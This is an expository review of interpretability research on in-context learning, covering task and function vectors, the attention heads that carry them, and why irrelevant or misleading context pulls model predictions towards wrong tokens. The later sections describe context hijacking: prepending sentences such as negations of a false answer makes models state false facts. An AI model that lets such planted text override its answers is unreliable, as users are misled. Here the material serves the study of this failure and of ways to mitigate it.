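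Heads 30 and 31 in layer 24 stood out. The paper patches heads in pairs because Gemma 2 uses grouped-query attention, in which heads share keys and values. When the source prompt mapped universities to telephone codes and the other prompt mapped cities to capitals, patching this pair moved the type-corrected answer into the top 10 at least 73% of the time and made it the top answer in more than 40% of cases. Without the patch, it usually ranked in the hundreds or thousands. In four other combinations that ended in a capital, the answer reached the top 10 in 59% to 69% of cases, and two of those experiments also patched a second pair in layer 35.

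To help narrow down what the heads carry, the paper compared the outputs of the pair on 120 prompts about Italy or Spain, covering every combination of input and output type. Outputs for the same country were similar whether the prompt named a city, a university or a landmark. This is evidence against the idea that the heads merely pass on the name in the prompt.

Other heads, mostly in deeper layers, responded to the output type and hardly at all to the country. Their activations for "capital" were similar even when the outputs were shuffled among the examples, which left only one pattern, that every output was a capital. The MLPs at the last position had weaker effects and also responded mainly to output type.

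### What patching a head can and cannot show

These experiments are good evidence that the pair's output contains information that determines the country, and that later layers can use it to produce a different kind of answer. They don't show that the pair computed the country, because patching replaces a head's output regardless of where the information in it came from. Early MLPs could have added "Canada" to the residual stream at "Oshawa", as Geva and colleagues found for other subjects, and the heads could have only moved it to the last position. The paper's description of the heads as "bridge-resolving" therefore goes further than this evidence supports. Patching the residual stream at "Oshawa" layer by layer would show where the country first becomes available.

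A second set of puzzles, about 36 companies, makes a transport role more plausible. In each puzzle, an unnamed company links two things, such as a product and a founder. Six pairs of heads, 0.8% of the model's total, had the strongest effects, and they included both pairs from the country experiments. If the same heads handle countries and companies, they may carry whatever entity the prompt implies, while other parts of the model supply the facts.

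Patching also can't distinguish between the last two rows of the table. A vector that represents Canada itself and a vector that lists Ottawa, the code 1 and other Canadian attributes could have the same effect, because the later heads would select the right type of answer from either. The paper partly addresses this by showing that the model gives very little probability to a capital when the prompt calls for a telephone code. But that result concerns the model's final output, and the head's output could still contain a capital that has no effect until a later layer selects it.

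The prompts also limit what researchers can discover about a head. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, decompose a head's query-key weights into pairs of directions, each of which can raise attention between one kind of token and another. In the small model Llama 3.2-1B, one pair in head 25 of layer 11 links words about festivals to words about seasons and holidays, so that "pumpkin" attends to "Halloween". Removing that pair of directions weakened this attention. Another pair in the same head concerns places. A researcher who patched the head only on prompts about Halloween would miss the second function. (An automatic method wrote these descriptions, and Cho and colleagues warn that such methods can produce plausible descriptions even of random directions.)

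### The effect of more examples and a larger model

Gemma's pair of heads carried information about the country even when the prompt had few examples, but that information had little influence on the answer. After patching, 70% of the type-corrected answers ranked within roughly the top 1,000 with two examples, and within about the top 10 with 20 examples. The outputs for different countries also became easier to tell apart, though they were already fairly distinct with very few examples. The additional examples seem mainly to change whether later layers use the country information.

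In Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model from the same family, a few heads also favour the type-corrected answer after patching, but the effects are smaller and the representations of different countries overlap more. With 20 examples, the model's accuracy was 72% when mapping cities to capitals and 26% when mapping universities to capitals. It was 58% when mapping universities to telephone codes, so the model must often have had enough information to identify a university's country even when it failed to name the capital. The paper conjectures that larger models have more specialised heads, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

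### Concepts that vary continuously

To study concepts that vary by degrees, such as a number or a radius, rather than discrete ones such as a country, the paper trains small transformers from scratch, with two layers and one attention head per layer. One task adds a hidden number $k$ to every input, as in "5, 9. 3, 7. 1, 5. 2," where $k$ is 4 and the answer is 6. Linear probes could read $k$ from the output of the second attention layer, and the MLP after it computed the answer. The paper averages this attention output over 200 sequences with the same $k$ to get a task vector for each value of $k$.

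For 4, 8 or 16 values of $k$, the task vectors lay almost exactly on a straight line, ordered by $k$, with more than 99.9% of their variance along one direction. Replacing the task vector with one partway between the vectors for the smallest and largest $k$ made the model add a number in between, and the expected answer was nearly always among its top three predictions.

The geometry changed when the values were closer together. With 32 consecutive values, accuracy fell to about 90%, and the vectors formed a small helix in three dimensions, with odd and even numbers on separate arcs. So a model does not always represent a number along a single line, even when the tasks differ only in that number.

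In another experiment, the model predicted points on a circle of unknown radius. The task vectors formed a smooth curve, ordered by radius, and two dimensions accounted for 94% to 97% of their variance. Interpolating between two task vectors again produced intermediate values, here of the radius. For rectangles whose two side lengths were hidden, the vectors formed a surface, and two dimensions accounted for 92% of their variance.

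These percentages describe averages over many sequences, so they give little information about how much the vector varies between individual prompts with the same hidden value. The models were also trained on only one family of tasks. A language model has to represent numbers alongside everything else, so its geometry could be less regular.

### A task vector plus a query vector

Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts*, offer a theory of how training could lead attention to extract a task vector. They give each task $k$ two vectors of length one, at right angles to each other and to the vectors of all other tasks. The vector $a_k$ represents the high-level task concept, such as "capital of". The vector $b_k$ represents a low-level word concept with two values, $+b_k$ and $-b_k$, which could stand for France and Italy. Apart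 from noise,

$$\text{France} = 0.1a + b, \quad \text{Italy} = 0.1a - b, \quad \text{Paris} = a + b, \quad \text{Rome} = a - b .$$

A country and its capital share a word concept, but the capital has a much larger task component, so adding $a$ to a country gives almost exactly its capital. Bu and colleagues base this arrangement on activations in GPT-2 medium, where countries and capitals approximately follow it.

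Their network has one attention head. It averages the tokens before the last, applies the value matrix, rescales the result to length one and adds the last token, which is the query:

$$h = \frac{W_V \sum_{l<L} \alpha_l\, t_l}{\big\lVert W_V \sum_{l<L} \alpha_l\, t_l \big\rVert} + t_L .$$

In the example prompt "Italy Rome France", the first two tokens receive equal attention, and their sum is $1.1a - 2b$. If the value matrix keeps only the task component, rescaling gives $a$, and adding France gives $1.1a + b$. If the value matrix keeps everything, rescaling gives about $0.48a - 0.88b$, and adding France gives $0.58a + 0.12b$. The table shows the resulting logits, with every token in the vocabulary scaled to length one, as in the paper.

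| Token | Direction | Logit with the task component only | Logit with everything let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | $a + b$ | 1.48 | 0.50 |
| France | $0.1a + b$ | 1.10 | 0.18 |
| capital | $a$ | 1.10 | 0.58 |
| Rome | $a - b$ | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| Italy | $0.1a - b$ | −0.89 | −0.07 |

In the second case, the word concept from the example about Italy nearly cancels the one from France, and the network outputs "capital" instead of "Paris". To output the right answer, the network needs a value matrix that removes the word concepts of the examples.

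Bu and colleagues prove that the training data determine whether gradient descent finds such a matrix. In their question-answer data, each sentence consists of filler tokens, a token for the task, a query word and its answer. After enough training on this data, the attention output points almost entirely along the right task vector, and the error on prompts made of word-label pairs becomes as small as desired. If the model is instead trained on word-label pairs, the attention output mixes task and word concepts, and the error stays above a fixed level. In simulations with two tasks, the error fell to zero after question-answer training but remained at about 0.2 after word-label training, even with more than twice as many passes through the data.

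The reason is that attention excludes the last token, which in the question-answer sentences is the query word. The value matrix therefore never receives a word concept during training, so it doesn't learn one. In word-label prompts, however, every example contains a word concept. If a value of that concept happens to appear with a particular answer more often than it should, the value matrix learns that association. Bu and colleagues call this harmful memorisation.

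Such coincidences should become rarer as the training set grows, because the word concepts in the examples are independent of the one in the query. If they cause the failure of word-label training, the problem should fade with more data. But the theorem requires a minimum number of samples and sets no maximum, so it predicts failure on very large datasets too. The simulations used 200 training samples, so this prediction still needs to be tested on larger datasets.

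The favourable result for question-answer data also relies on strong assumptions. One token in the question explicitly identifies the task, so during training the network only has to select that token. The query must come last, because the residual connection adds only the last token to the prediction. In "The capital of France is", the last token is "is", so an earlier layer would have to move information about "France" to that position, as two heads do in GPT-2 small.

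Paris and France share $b$ from the start, so the vectors already encode which capital belongs to which country, and the network does not learn these facts. Each task also has only two possible answers. Each word in the output vocabulary belongs to a single task, so the earlier example of Curie, who was born in Warsaw and worked in Paris, would need one "Paris" for birthplaces and another for workplaces.

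Within these limits, the theory explains how a model can derive the vector to add from examples in a prompt, which static word vectors do not explain. It also covers new word concepts at right angles to the old ones, new tasks whose vectors are positive combinations of learned ones, and prompts that mix up to three tasks. For mixed prompts, the attention output is a weighted average of the task vectors. Bu and colleagues compare this to Bayesian averaging over concepts, although their result does not imply that the weights equal the posterior.

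### A conceptual subspace in Llama-3.1 70B

In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in the residual stream that many layers share, rather than starting from single heads. In their main task, a reverse dictionary covering 1,854 objects, the model reads a description such as "Earth's natural satellite" and has to produce "moon". The accuracy of the 80-layer Llama-3.1 70B rose from 75% with one example to 88% with 24.

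The main directions of variation at the last position changed quickly from layer to layer until about layers 36 to 40, then remained similar. Xu and colleagues extracted a subspace common to the middle and late layers, using a statistical method that finds matching patterns across several datasets. They then changed the descriptions, the labels or the query in a prompt and patched back only the part of the original activation that lay in this subspace.

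| Corrupted part of the prompt | Best layer, approximately | Lost log-probability recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions in the examples | 40 | 91% |
| Words that label the examples | 40 | 88% |
| Query description | 42 | 98% |

With only the subspace kept, the model retained most of its performance until the last layers. Removing the subspace at the most sensitive layers lowered the log-probability of the right word by more than 1, which means its probability fell to less than 37% of its former value. Performance did not collapse, which suggests that other directions carry some of the same information.

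Patching random subspaces of the same size recovered much less, but this control is weaker than it may appear. As Xu and colleagues acknowledge, their method is biased towards directions along which activations vary strongly, and random directions capture little of that variation. A better control would use directions along which activations vary just as strongly but which do not persist across layers.

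Xu and colleagues found evidence that the subspace has a consistent internal structure by transferring differences between concepts from one set of examples to another. They took the difference between the activations for two objects under the first set, rotated it to fit the second, and added it to the activation for one of the objects under the second set. This moved the prediction strongly towards the other object, even for objects they had not used to fit the rotation. With more examples, the effect came close to that of patching within a single context.

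Attention heads in layers 17 to 40 contribute much of the information. When Xu and colleagues corrupted the examples, the heads with significant effects were concentrated in those layers. Before layer 38, these heads attended mainly to the examples' descriptions, labels and separators, and their outputs aligned more closely with the subspace than those of other heads. After about layer 40, attention shifted to the query. Heads in the last two layers may turn the result into a word.

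It is still unclear whether the model uses the subspace to represent the object or to prepare the word for it, because the concept of the moon and the answer "moon" always occur together in this task. The fall in recovery at the last layers is consistent with a change from concept to word, but prompts that ask for the same object in two languages would separate the two more directly.

### Heads that cause a task and heads that encode it

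In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) varied both the language and the form of the question. They studied seven relations, including antonyms and causes, using open-ended prompts in English and another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. They measured two properties of each attention head in four Llama and Qwen models.

Opiełka and colleagues scored attention heads in two ways. To measure causal effect, they broke the relation in a prompt, for example by changing "hot → cold" to "house → cold", and tested how much restoring one head's usual output raised the probability of the right answer. The sum of the outputs of the highest-scoring heads is a function vector. To measure consistency, they tested how closely a head's pattern of similarities between prompts followed the relation, regardless of format. The heads that scored highest on this measure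 give what they call a concept vector.

In every model, the top five heads on one measure were all different from the top five on the other. The two groups are still somewhat related, since their top 100 heads had between 6 and 39 in common, depending on the model, about three to seven times as many as two random selections would share.

A steering experiment shows the difference. The prompt mixed examples of antonyms with translations into French and ended with "salty". Without steering, Llama-3.1 70B's most likely next token was the first part of the French translation, at 49%, while "sweet" had a probability of 2%. Opiełka and colleagues then added a vector for the antonym relation, taken from prompts in one of the three formats. The table shows which token's probability increased most.

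| Format that supplied the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open-ended French | Start of a French antonym, +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | Opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The function vector carried over the format of its source. The concept vector favoured the English antonym each time, but across the experiments its effects were usually smaller when the formats matched, and it had almost no effect in prompts without examples. It could strengthen a relation already in the prompt but could not introduce one.

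Patching between formats again identified function-vector heads and none of the top concept-vector heads. Opiełka and colleagues suggest two explanations, but their experiments do not distinguish between them. The concept-vector heads might detect the relation while the function-vector heads carry it out, or the concept-vector heads might belong to a backup circuit that has little effect while the main one works.

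Opiełka and colleagues' results challenge Bu and colleagues' assumption of a single vector for each task. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, so Opiełka and colleagues propose that the task vector also depends on the format. The angle alone is weak evidence for this. Function vectors from prompts of the same type had an average cosine similarity of about 0.90, so the format accounts for most of each vector. Suppose each vector is the sum of a format component of length 3 and a relation component of length 1, and that different components are at right angles. Two relations in the same format then have a similarity of 9/10, while the same relation in two formats has a similarity of only 1/10, even though its relation component is identical. Subtracting the average vector for each format would better test whether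 a common component exists. The steering results are stronger evidence because they show that the format component affects the output.

Saying that a model has a concept of antonyms is therefore ambiguous. It can mean that some activation makes the model produce antonyms, or that some activation is the same wherever antonymy is involved, and different heads best fit each description. If a latent concept is a hidden variable that makes certain continuations likely, function vectors fit the definition well, but the variable is closer to "antonym in French" than to "antonym". This agrees with Wang and colleagues' use of the term, in which the hidden task variable includes the format of the examples. Concept vectors are closer to the everyday meaning of a concept, a relation that stays the same across languages and types of question, but they affect the model's answer less.

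The country heads in Gemma do not clearly belong to either category. Patching them changed the model's answer, and their outputs clustered by country across cities, universities and landmarks. But every prompt was an English list of pairs, and a country is an entity rather than a relation. Repeating the Oshawa puzzle in French or as a multiple-choice question would show whether the same two heads still carry the concept of Canada.

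## Why context can pull a prediction towards the wrong token

A model that relies on clues in its prompt can be misled by some of them. GPT-2 completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", but if the prompt first states that the Eiffel Tower is not in Chicago, it answers "Chicago". Jiang and colleagues call this context hijacking, which means changing a model's factual answer by adding text that doesn't alter the facts. They attribute it to association, with the added words making the prompt resemble prompts that have a different answer. A simpler rival explanation is that language models raise the score of almost any token already in the prompt.

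### Hijacking facts in CounterFact

In 2024, Jiang and colleagues tested GPT-2, LLaMA-2-7B, and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2B on CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 facts. Each item pairs a prompt, such as "Eiffel Tower can be found in", with a true answer (Paris) and a false one of the same kind (Guam). Their efficacy score is the share of items for which the model gives the false answer a higher probability than the true one. The false answer doesn't have to be the model's top choice, so the score is not quite an error rate.

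They first put "Do not think of Guam." before the prompt, one to five times. The score rose significantly with one copy and further with more. They then used negations specific to each relation, such as "Kalamazoo County is not located in Indiana" and "Anatole France cannot speak English". The pattern was the same in all four relations they tried. They describe these additions as factually correct, but the dataset records only that Anatole France's native language was French, so the claim that he cannot speak English could be false, though it still gives a reader no reason to answer "English".

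In the reverse test, putting "Do not think of Paris." before the prompt lowered the score. The earlier test with "France" in place of "French" also worked in reverse, since naming the country that goes with the right language lowered the score.

Some models took more context to mislead than others. One negated sentence about Chicago was enough for GPT-2 and the base Gemma. Misleading the instruction-tuned Gemma also took a statement that the Chicago river is in Chicago, and misleading LLaMA-2-7B took eight copies of the negated sentence.

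These tests show that "not" fails to cancel the effect of the word after it. Showing that "not" has no effect at all would require a comparison with "Think of Guam". *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) makes a similar comparison inside the model by measuring how well a concept can be recovered from the activations. Recovery was best when the prompt only mentioned the concept, somewhat worse when the prompt included an instruction to suppress it, and far worse when the concept was absent. These results suggest that negation weakens a concept without removing it.

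Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025) found in *Don't Think of the White Bear* that an instruction not to mention a word made the word more accessible immediately afterwards. Longer or more meaningful text after the instruction strengthened this rebound, while repetitive text helped suppression. Jiang and colleagues repeated the instruction itself, so their result on repetition does not contradict this. Mann and colleagues traced the rebound to a few middle-layer heads that amplify the forbidden word, whereas early layers suppress it.

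### Larger and newer models

Larger models are somewhat harder to mislead. *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (2025) reports that it takes more added sentences to make a deeper model misstate a fact, such as Rafael Nadal's best sport. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested 31 models on direct contradictions such as "The capital of Poland is London." Models were more likely to keep their memorised answer if they were larger or if the question was about a frequently mentioned entity, though model families differed substantially. Direct contradiction differs from hijacking because a user who supplies new information may want the model to follow it.

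In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) measured how often models still answer correctly in their own words. They asked questions such as "Which country is Tokyo in?" after adding a true statement about another subject ("Paris is part of France.") or a false one about the same subject ("Tokyo is part of France."). The table averages their results for Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

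| Text before the question | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 80% |
| True statement about another subject | 36% | 76% |
| False statement about the same subject | 30% | 63% |
| The model's own earlier answer | 67% | 72% |

Instruction tuning removed most of the harm from the irrelevant true statement, but much less of the harm from the false one. A pull towards a wrong word does not explain all of the lost accuracy. The instruction-tuned Gemma's accuracy fell from 81% to 53% when the prompt included its own earlier answer, which was usually right. The added text must also have changed how the model continued, for instance by making a second answer less likely.

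### Mixing two contexts in the eight-token task

Latent concept association makes the association-based explanation precise. Each output has its own distribution of context tokens, and the network predicts the output whose distribution the context resembles most. Adding tokens typical of another output therefore moves the prediction towards that output.

Take 000 as the target in the eight-token example, and replace a share $p$ of a long context with tokens drawn for a rival answer. Attention is uniform, so each candidate's logit becomes a weighted average of its logits in the two unmixed contexts. The target leads the rival by some gap $g$ in its own context and trails by the same $g$ in the rival's, which leaves a margin of

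$$(1-p)\,g - p\,g = (1-2p)\,g .$$

| Rival | Distance from 000 | No mixing | $p = 0.25$ | $p = 0.4$ | $p = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 011 | 2 | 0.204 | 0.102 | 0.041 | 0 |
| 111 | 3 | 0.447 | 0.224 | 0.089 | 0 |
| 001 | 1 | 0.534 | 0.267 | 0.107 | 0 |

At an even mix, every wrong token ties with the correct one, however large the initial gap. In a finite context, chance causes some errors before the mix is even. In contexts of 64 tokens, 011 ranks above 000 about 4% of the time at $p = 0.25$ and about 23% of the time at $p = 0.4$.

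Jiang and colleagues ran this experiment on trained one-layer networks. They drew a true and a false target, generated a context for each, and mixed the two contexts at rates from 0 to 1. As the rate increased, the networks predicted the true target less often and the false one more often. Some crossover was inevitable, because at a rate of 1 the context is the one generated for the false target. The experiment confirms that the networks' predictions depend on both sets of clues, but it can't show that large language models are hijacked for the same reason.

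Hijacking a real model also means adding words rather than replacing half the prompt, and a few well-chosen tokens can be enough. In a 64-token context for 000, whether 000 or 011 ranks higher depends on the counts of 100 and 111, and 100 appears about 13 more times on average. Adding 14 copies of 111 therefore puts 011, 101 and 110 ahead of 000, but lengthens the context by less than a quarter.

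Averaging also suggests why repeating a distracting sentence pulls the prediction further towards the wrong token. With $k$ copies of "The Eiffel Tower is not in Chicago" before the question, the prompt mentions Chicago $k$ times and the tower $k+1$ times, so the ratio of misleading to helpful mentions rises from 1/2 with one copy to 8/9 with eight. Copies of "Do not think of Guam" never mention the tower, so the ratio is $k$ and has no upper limit.

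However, the 14 copies of 111 raise the logits of 111's neighbours but not of 111 itself, because the hand-built value matrix doesn't link a token to itself. This explanation therefore fits the case where "France" makes "French" more likely, but not the main hijacking result, where "Do not think of Guam" makes "Guam" more likely.

### Contextual entrainment

The rival explanation starts from literal repetition. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) defines contextual entrainment as the rise in a token's score merely because it has already appeared in the prompt. Unlike the copying done by induction heads, it doesn't require an earlier cue to reappear. Niu, Yuan and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL and four Llama models on questions preceded by one of four types of context. For the question "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are", with "orange" as the correct answer, the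 contexts were as follows.

| Type | Added text | Token that should gain |
|---|---|---|
| Related | "On the inside, bananas are white." | white |
| Irrelevant | "The capital of Canada is Ottawa." | Ottawa |
| Random | "Promotion" | Promotion |
| Counterfactual | "On the inside, bananas are green." | green |

The added token became more likely in every model and with every type of context, including a single random word. Such tokens usually start with a probability between 0.00001 and 0.001, and the context could raise it 10- to 100-fold, a gain of roughly 2.3 to 4.6 logits. Even the highest starting probability combined with the largest increase gives only about 10%. Entrainment is therefore widespread, but it is rarely enough on its own to change the answer.

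The meaning of the context affects how strongly it pulls a prediction. Before a question about Greece, the false sentence "Japan is in Africa" raised the score of "Africa" more than the true sentence "Japan is in Asia" raised the score of "Asia". Neither sentence is about Greece, so the effect did not come from a conflict between the prompt and a stored fact about Greece.

*Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured the same effect in models of increasing size. The table compares the smallest and largest Cerebras-GPT models, which have 111 million and 13 billion parameters. A negative lead means the distractor, the wrong token from the context, scores higher than the correct answer.

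| Context | Rise in distractor's logit | Rise in correct answer's logit | Correct answer's lead with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 9.69 → 2.30 | 3.20 → 1.23 | −5.53 → 1.03 |
| Related | 7.06 → 3.90 | 1.35 → 3.34 | −4.09 → 4.37 |
| Irrelevant | 3.02 → 4.61 | 0.05 → 0.17 | 3.33 → 5.96 |
| Random | 0.82 → 1.97 | 0.10 → −0.21 | 5.54 → 8.24 |

Larger models resist related and counterfactual distractors better than smaller ones, but they raise the scores of irrelevant and random tokens more. The Pythia models showed the same pattern. The correct answer's lead over random tokens also grows with model size, so the stronger response to those tokens is less of a problem than it sounds.

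The counterfactual row is not directly comparable with Niu and colleagues' result. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, the false statement is about the subject of the question, as in "The capital of Germany is Munich. The capital of Germany is". The statement could affect a larger model less just because that model has learned the capital better. This explanation would also fit the results on memorised answers in 31 models.

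### The heads behind entrainment

To find the heads responsible, Niu and colleagues attached a trainable on-off switch to each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained the switches to increase the correct answer's lead over the distractor while turning off as few heads as possible. For questions about capitals, the search selected 36 heads. The table shows the average logits on test facts held out from the search.

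| | No added context | With distracting context | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, all heads on | 19.51 | 20.68 | +1.17 |
| Distractor, all heads on | 8.75 | 12.99 | +4.24 |
| Correct answer, 36 heads off | 19.49 | 21.21 | +1.72 |
| Distractor, 36 heads off | 7.87 | 8.01 | +0.14 |

Removing the heads almost eliminated the distractor's gain. It reduced accuracy on tasks such as translation and spelling correction by at most about 3 percentage points. The correct capital ranked first in all four conditions, so these heads affected the size of its lead but not the answer.

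The search selected 30 to 110 heads for each of the 15 relations, or about 3% to just over 10% of the total. The sets differed between relations, with some overlap, so Niu and colleagues concluded that entrainment heads are relation-specific.

Two studies from 2026 find a larger shared component. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, searched for attention heads using prompts about 19 types of relation, such as countries and capitals, objects and their colours, or parts and wholes. Each prompt contained a true but irrelevant parallel fact, as in "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". They removed a set of heads and measured how much of the correct answer's lost margin this restored, with 1 meaning all of it.

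In Llama-3.1-8B, removing 80 heads found on a mixture of relations gave an average recovery of 1.46. Removing 80 heads found on the tested relation alone gave 1.40, and removing heads that the single-relation searches rarely selected gave 0.08. The mixed-relation set shared about 33 heads with each single-relation set, compared with 6 expected by chance.

Transfer between relations also depended on how similar they were in meaning. Zheng and Shi compared each set of heads with the average set tested on the same relation. Sets found on that exact relation recovered 0.51 more than average, sets from the same semantic family 0.07 more, and sets from other families 0.05 less. They conclude that a shared core of heads accounts for most of the recovery, with smaller contributions from heads specific to a family or a relation.

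A recovery above 1 means that the correct answer ends up further ahead than it was without the distractor. Niu and colleagues' table suggests that this happens because, when the heads are off, the context still raises the correct answer's logit by 1.72 but hardly raises the distractor's.

Liu and Chu measured entrainment for whole sentences, as the average rise in log-probability per token when the context already contains the sentence. For each of 16 relations, they trained a separate set of switches that could turn attention heads off, then selected the heads that at least eight sets turned off. These heads made up only 2% to 4% of each model's total.

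| Heads removed | Average entrainment | Accuracy without context | Accuracy with a true but irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | 77.5% | 60.7% |
| Random heads | 2.01 | 73.4% | 58.8% |
| Heads for the tested relation | 0.05 | 70.7% | 62.1% |
| Shared heads | 1.11 | 75.2% | 64.5% |

An entrainment of 2.02 means each token of the repeated sentence is about 7.5 times as likely. Turning off the heads found for the tested relation removes nearly all of this effect, but it also causes a larger drop in accuracy on ordinary questions. A plausible reason is that a search on one relation selects some heads that the model needs to recall facts of that kind. Zheng and Shi suggest the same explanation for their own results.

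### When related context improves the answer

Adding a sentence to the prompt can raise the logits of both the right answer and its competitor. In the largest Cerebras-GPT model, adding a related statement, such as "The capital of France is Paris" for a question about Germany's capital, raised the logit of the correct answer by 3.34 on average. The correct answer did not appear in the statement, so literal repetition can't explain the increase.

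Niu and colleagues give an example in which context shows that a prompt is meant literally. Llama-3.1-8B's top continuations of "In Argentina, people speak the language of" include "love" and "football". When "In Russia, the primary language is Russian" comes first, they change to "Spanish" and related tokens.

Association can explain this gain, since the sentence about Russian and the right answer both concern languages. The idea that one example reveals the task, as with the function vectors discussed earlier, can explain it too. The logits alone don't distinguish these explanations. Zheng and Shi's recovery scores also leave out most such cases, because they include only prompts in which the added fact lowered the correct answer's lead by at least 0.5 logits. About a quarter of their test prompts failed their criteria.

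### Which explanation fits which result

Each explanation accounts for some results that the other does not. In the table, "association" means the hand-built network for latent concept association, and "entrainment" means a gain limited to tokens already in the prompt.

| Observation | Association | Entrainment |
|---|---|---|
| "Do not think of Guam" raises "Guam" | Not predicted | Predicted |
| "France" raises "French" | Predicted | Not predicted |
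| A random word raises its own score | Not predicted | Predicted |
| A fact about France's capital raises "Berlin" | Predicted, through shared attributes | Not predicted |
| A false fact about Japan has a stronger pull than a true one | Not predicted | Not predicted |

Repeating Guam and running the reverse test, which mentions Paris, don't help to choose between association with similar places and the literal presence of the word as explanations. More mentions of Guam strengthen both, and mentioning Paris makes Paris a more likely prediction under either explanation.

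Both effects can exist in a single value matrix. If the embeddings are orthonormal, adding $\lambda I$ to Jiang and colleagues' matrix, where $I$ is the identity, makes the logit of token $t$

$$\text{share of } t\text{'s neighbours in the context} \;+\; \lambda \times \text{share of } t \text{ itself}.$$

A positive λ produces entrainment. The latent concept association task discourages this, since the first training step gives each token a negative link to itself. Training on ordinary text, where words tend to recur, should favour a positive λ. The lack of entrainment in Jiang and colleagues' network may therefore be due more to their task than to attention.

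*The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that both effects occur together. In five models, it studies intrusion heads, which attend to irrelevant text while contributing less to the correct answer. Compared with neutral filler, irrelevant text made these heads raise the logits of both the distractor tokens and other words from the same category. In Llama-3.1-8B, the contributions to the logits were 0.28 for the distractors and 0.12 for the category words. Across the five models, category words gained between about a sixth and just over half as much as the distractors.

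Some of the gain for related words could be a side effect of copying, because words with similar meanings have similar output vectors. But in a separate test on heads that copy tokens, all five models showed a larger gain for associated words than copying alone would produce, though sometimes only slightly larger.

When Niu and colleagues turned off the 36 entrainment heads, the context stopped boosting the distractor but still boosted the correct answer. The pull towards tokens that appear in the context is therefore at least partly separable from the context's helpful effect. One could test hijacking the same way, by turning off these heads and adding "France" before a question whose wrong answer is "French". If the context still boosted "French", the effect of association would not depend on those heads.

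Liu and Chu's results on model size also suggest two effects. For opinion statements, literal entrainment in the Qwen3 models fell from 3.91 at 0.6 billion parameters to 3.35 at 32 billion. But the gain for a statement of the opposite opinion, which was not in the prompt, grew with size in all four families tested, from about 0.4–0.6 to 0.8–1.0. Liu and Chu interpret this as a shift from repeating tokens to using the topic and style of the context. The evidence is limited because two statements on the same topic also share many words.

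### How irrelevant text weakens the right answer

In *The Intrusion Pathway*, adding "Computers are useful" to a question about Germany's capital lowered the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1, and adding a longer sentence about computers lowered it by 2.3. Neither account so far explains this drop. Raising the score of "Computers" reduces the probability of "Berlin" through softmax, but doesn't change its logit.

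Attention weights sum to one, so when other text gets more attention, the question gets less. The hand-built network shows the same effect. If we double the length of a long context for 000 by adding random tokens, the target's logit falls from 0.708 to 0.541 and its lead over 011 halves to 0.102, although the random tokens favour no answer.

The measurements support part of this explanation. The intrusion heads' output from the irrelevant words had almost no direct effect on the correct answer. The answer lost support because the heads contributed less from the question. Neutral filler caused much of the same loss, so the content of the added text was only partly responsible.

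Irrelevant text does more than shift attention, though. When Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues stopped middle-layer heads at the last position from reading the irrelevant text, the correct answer's logit rose by at most 0.17. Replacing those heads' outputs with those from a clean prompt recovered 41% to 90% of the drop in that logit in four of the five models. The irrelevant text must therefore also change what the heads read from other positions, or the queries they use to read it.

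Blocking access to irrelevant text worked better for the intrusion heads. Preventing about ten of these heads in each model from attending to the irrelevant text restored a little over half of the accuracy lost to it on four tasks, including mathematics problems and medical questions. The same heads, selected using factual recall, were used for every task. The method still requires the irrelevant part of the prompt to be identified, which a model would have to do itself when answering a real question.

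In Llama-3.1-8B, none of the top 20 intrusion heads are among Niu and colleagues' 36 entrainment heads for capitals. This is weak evidence that the groups are distinct, since two random sets of these sizes would not overlap about half the time. The heads' positions are stronger evidence, because 17 of the 20 intrusion heads are in the last third of the network, compared with three of the 36 entrainment heads.
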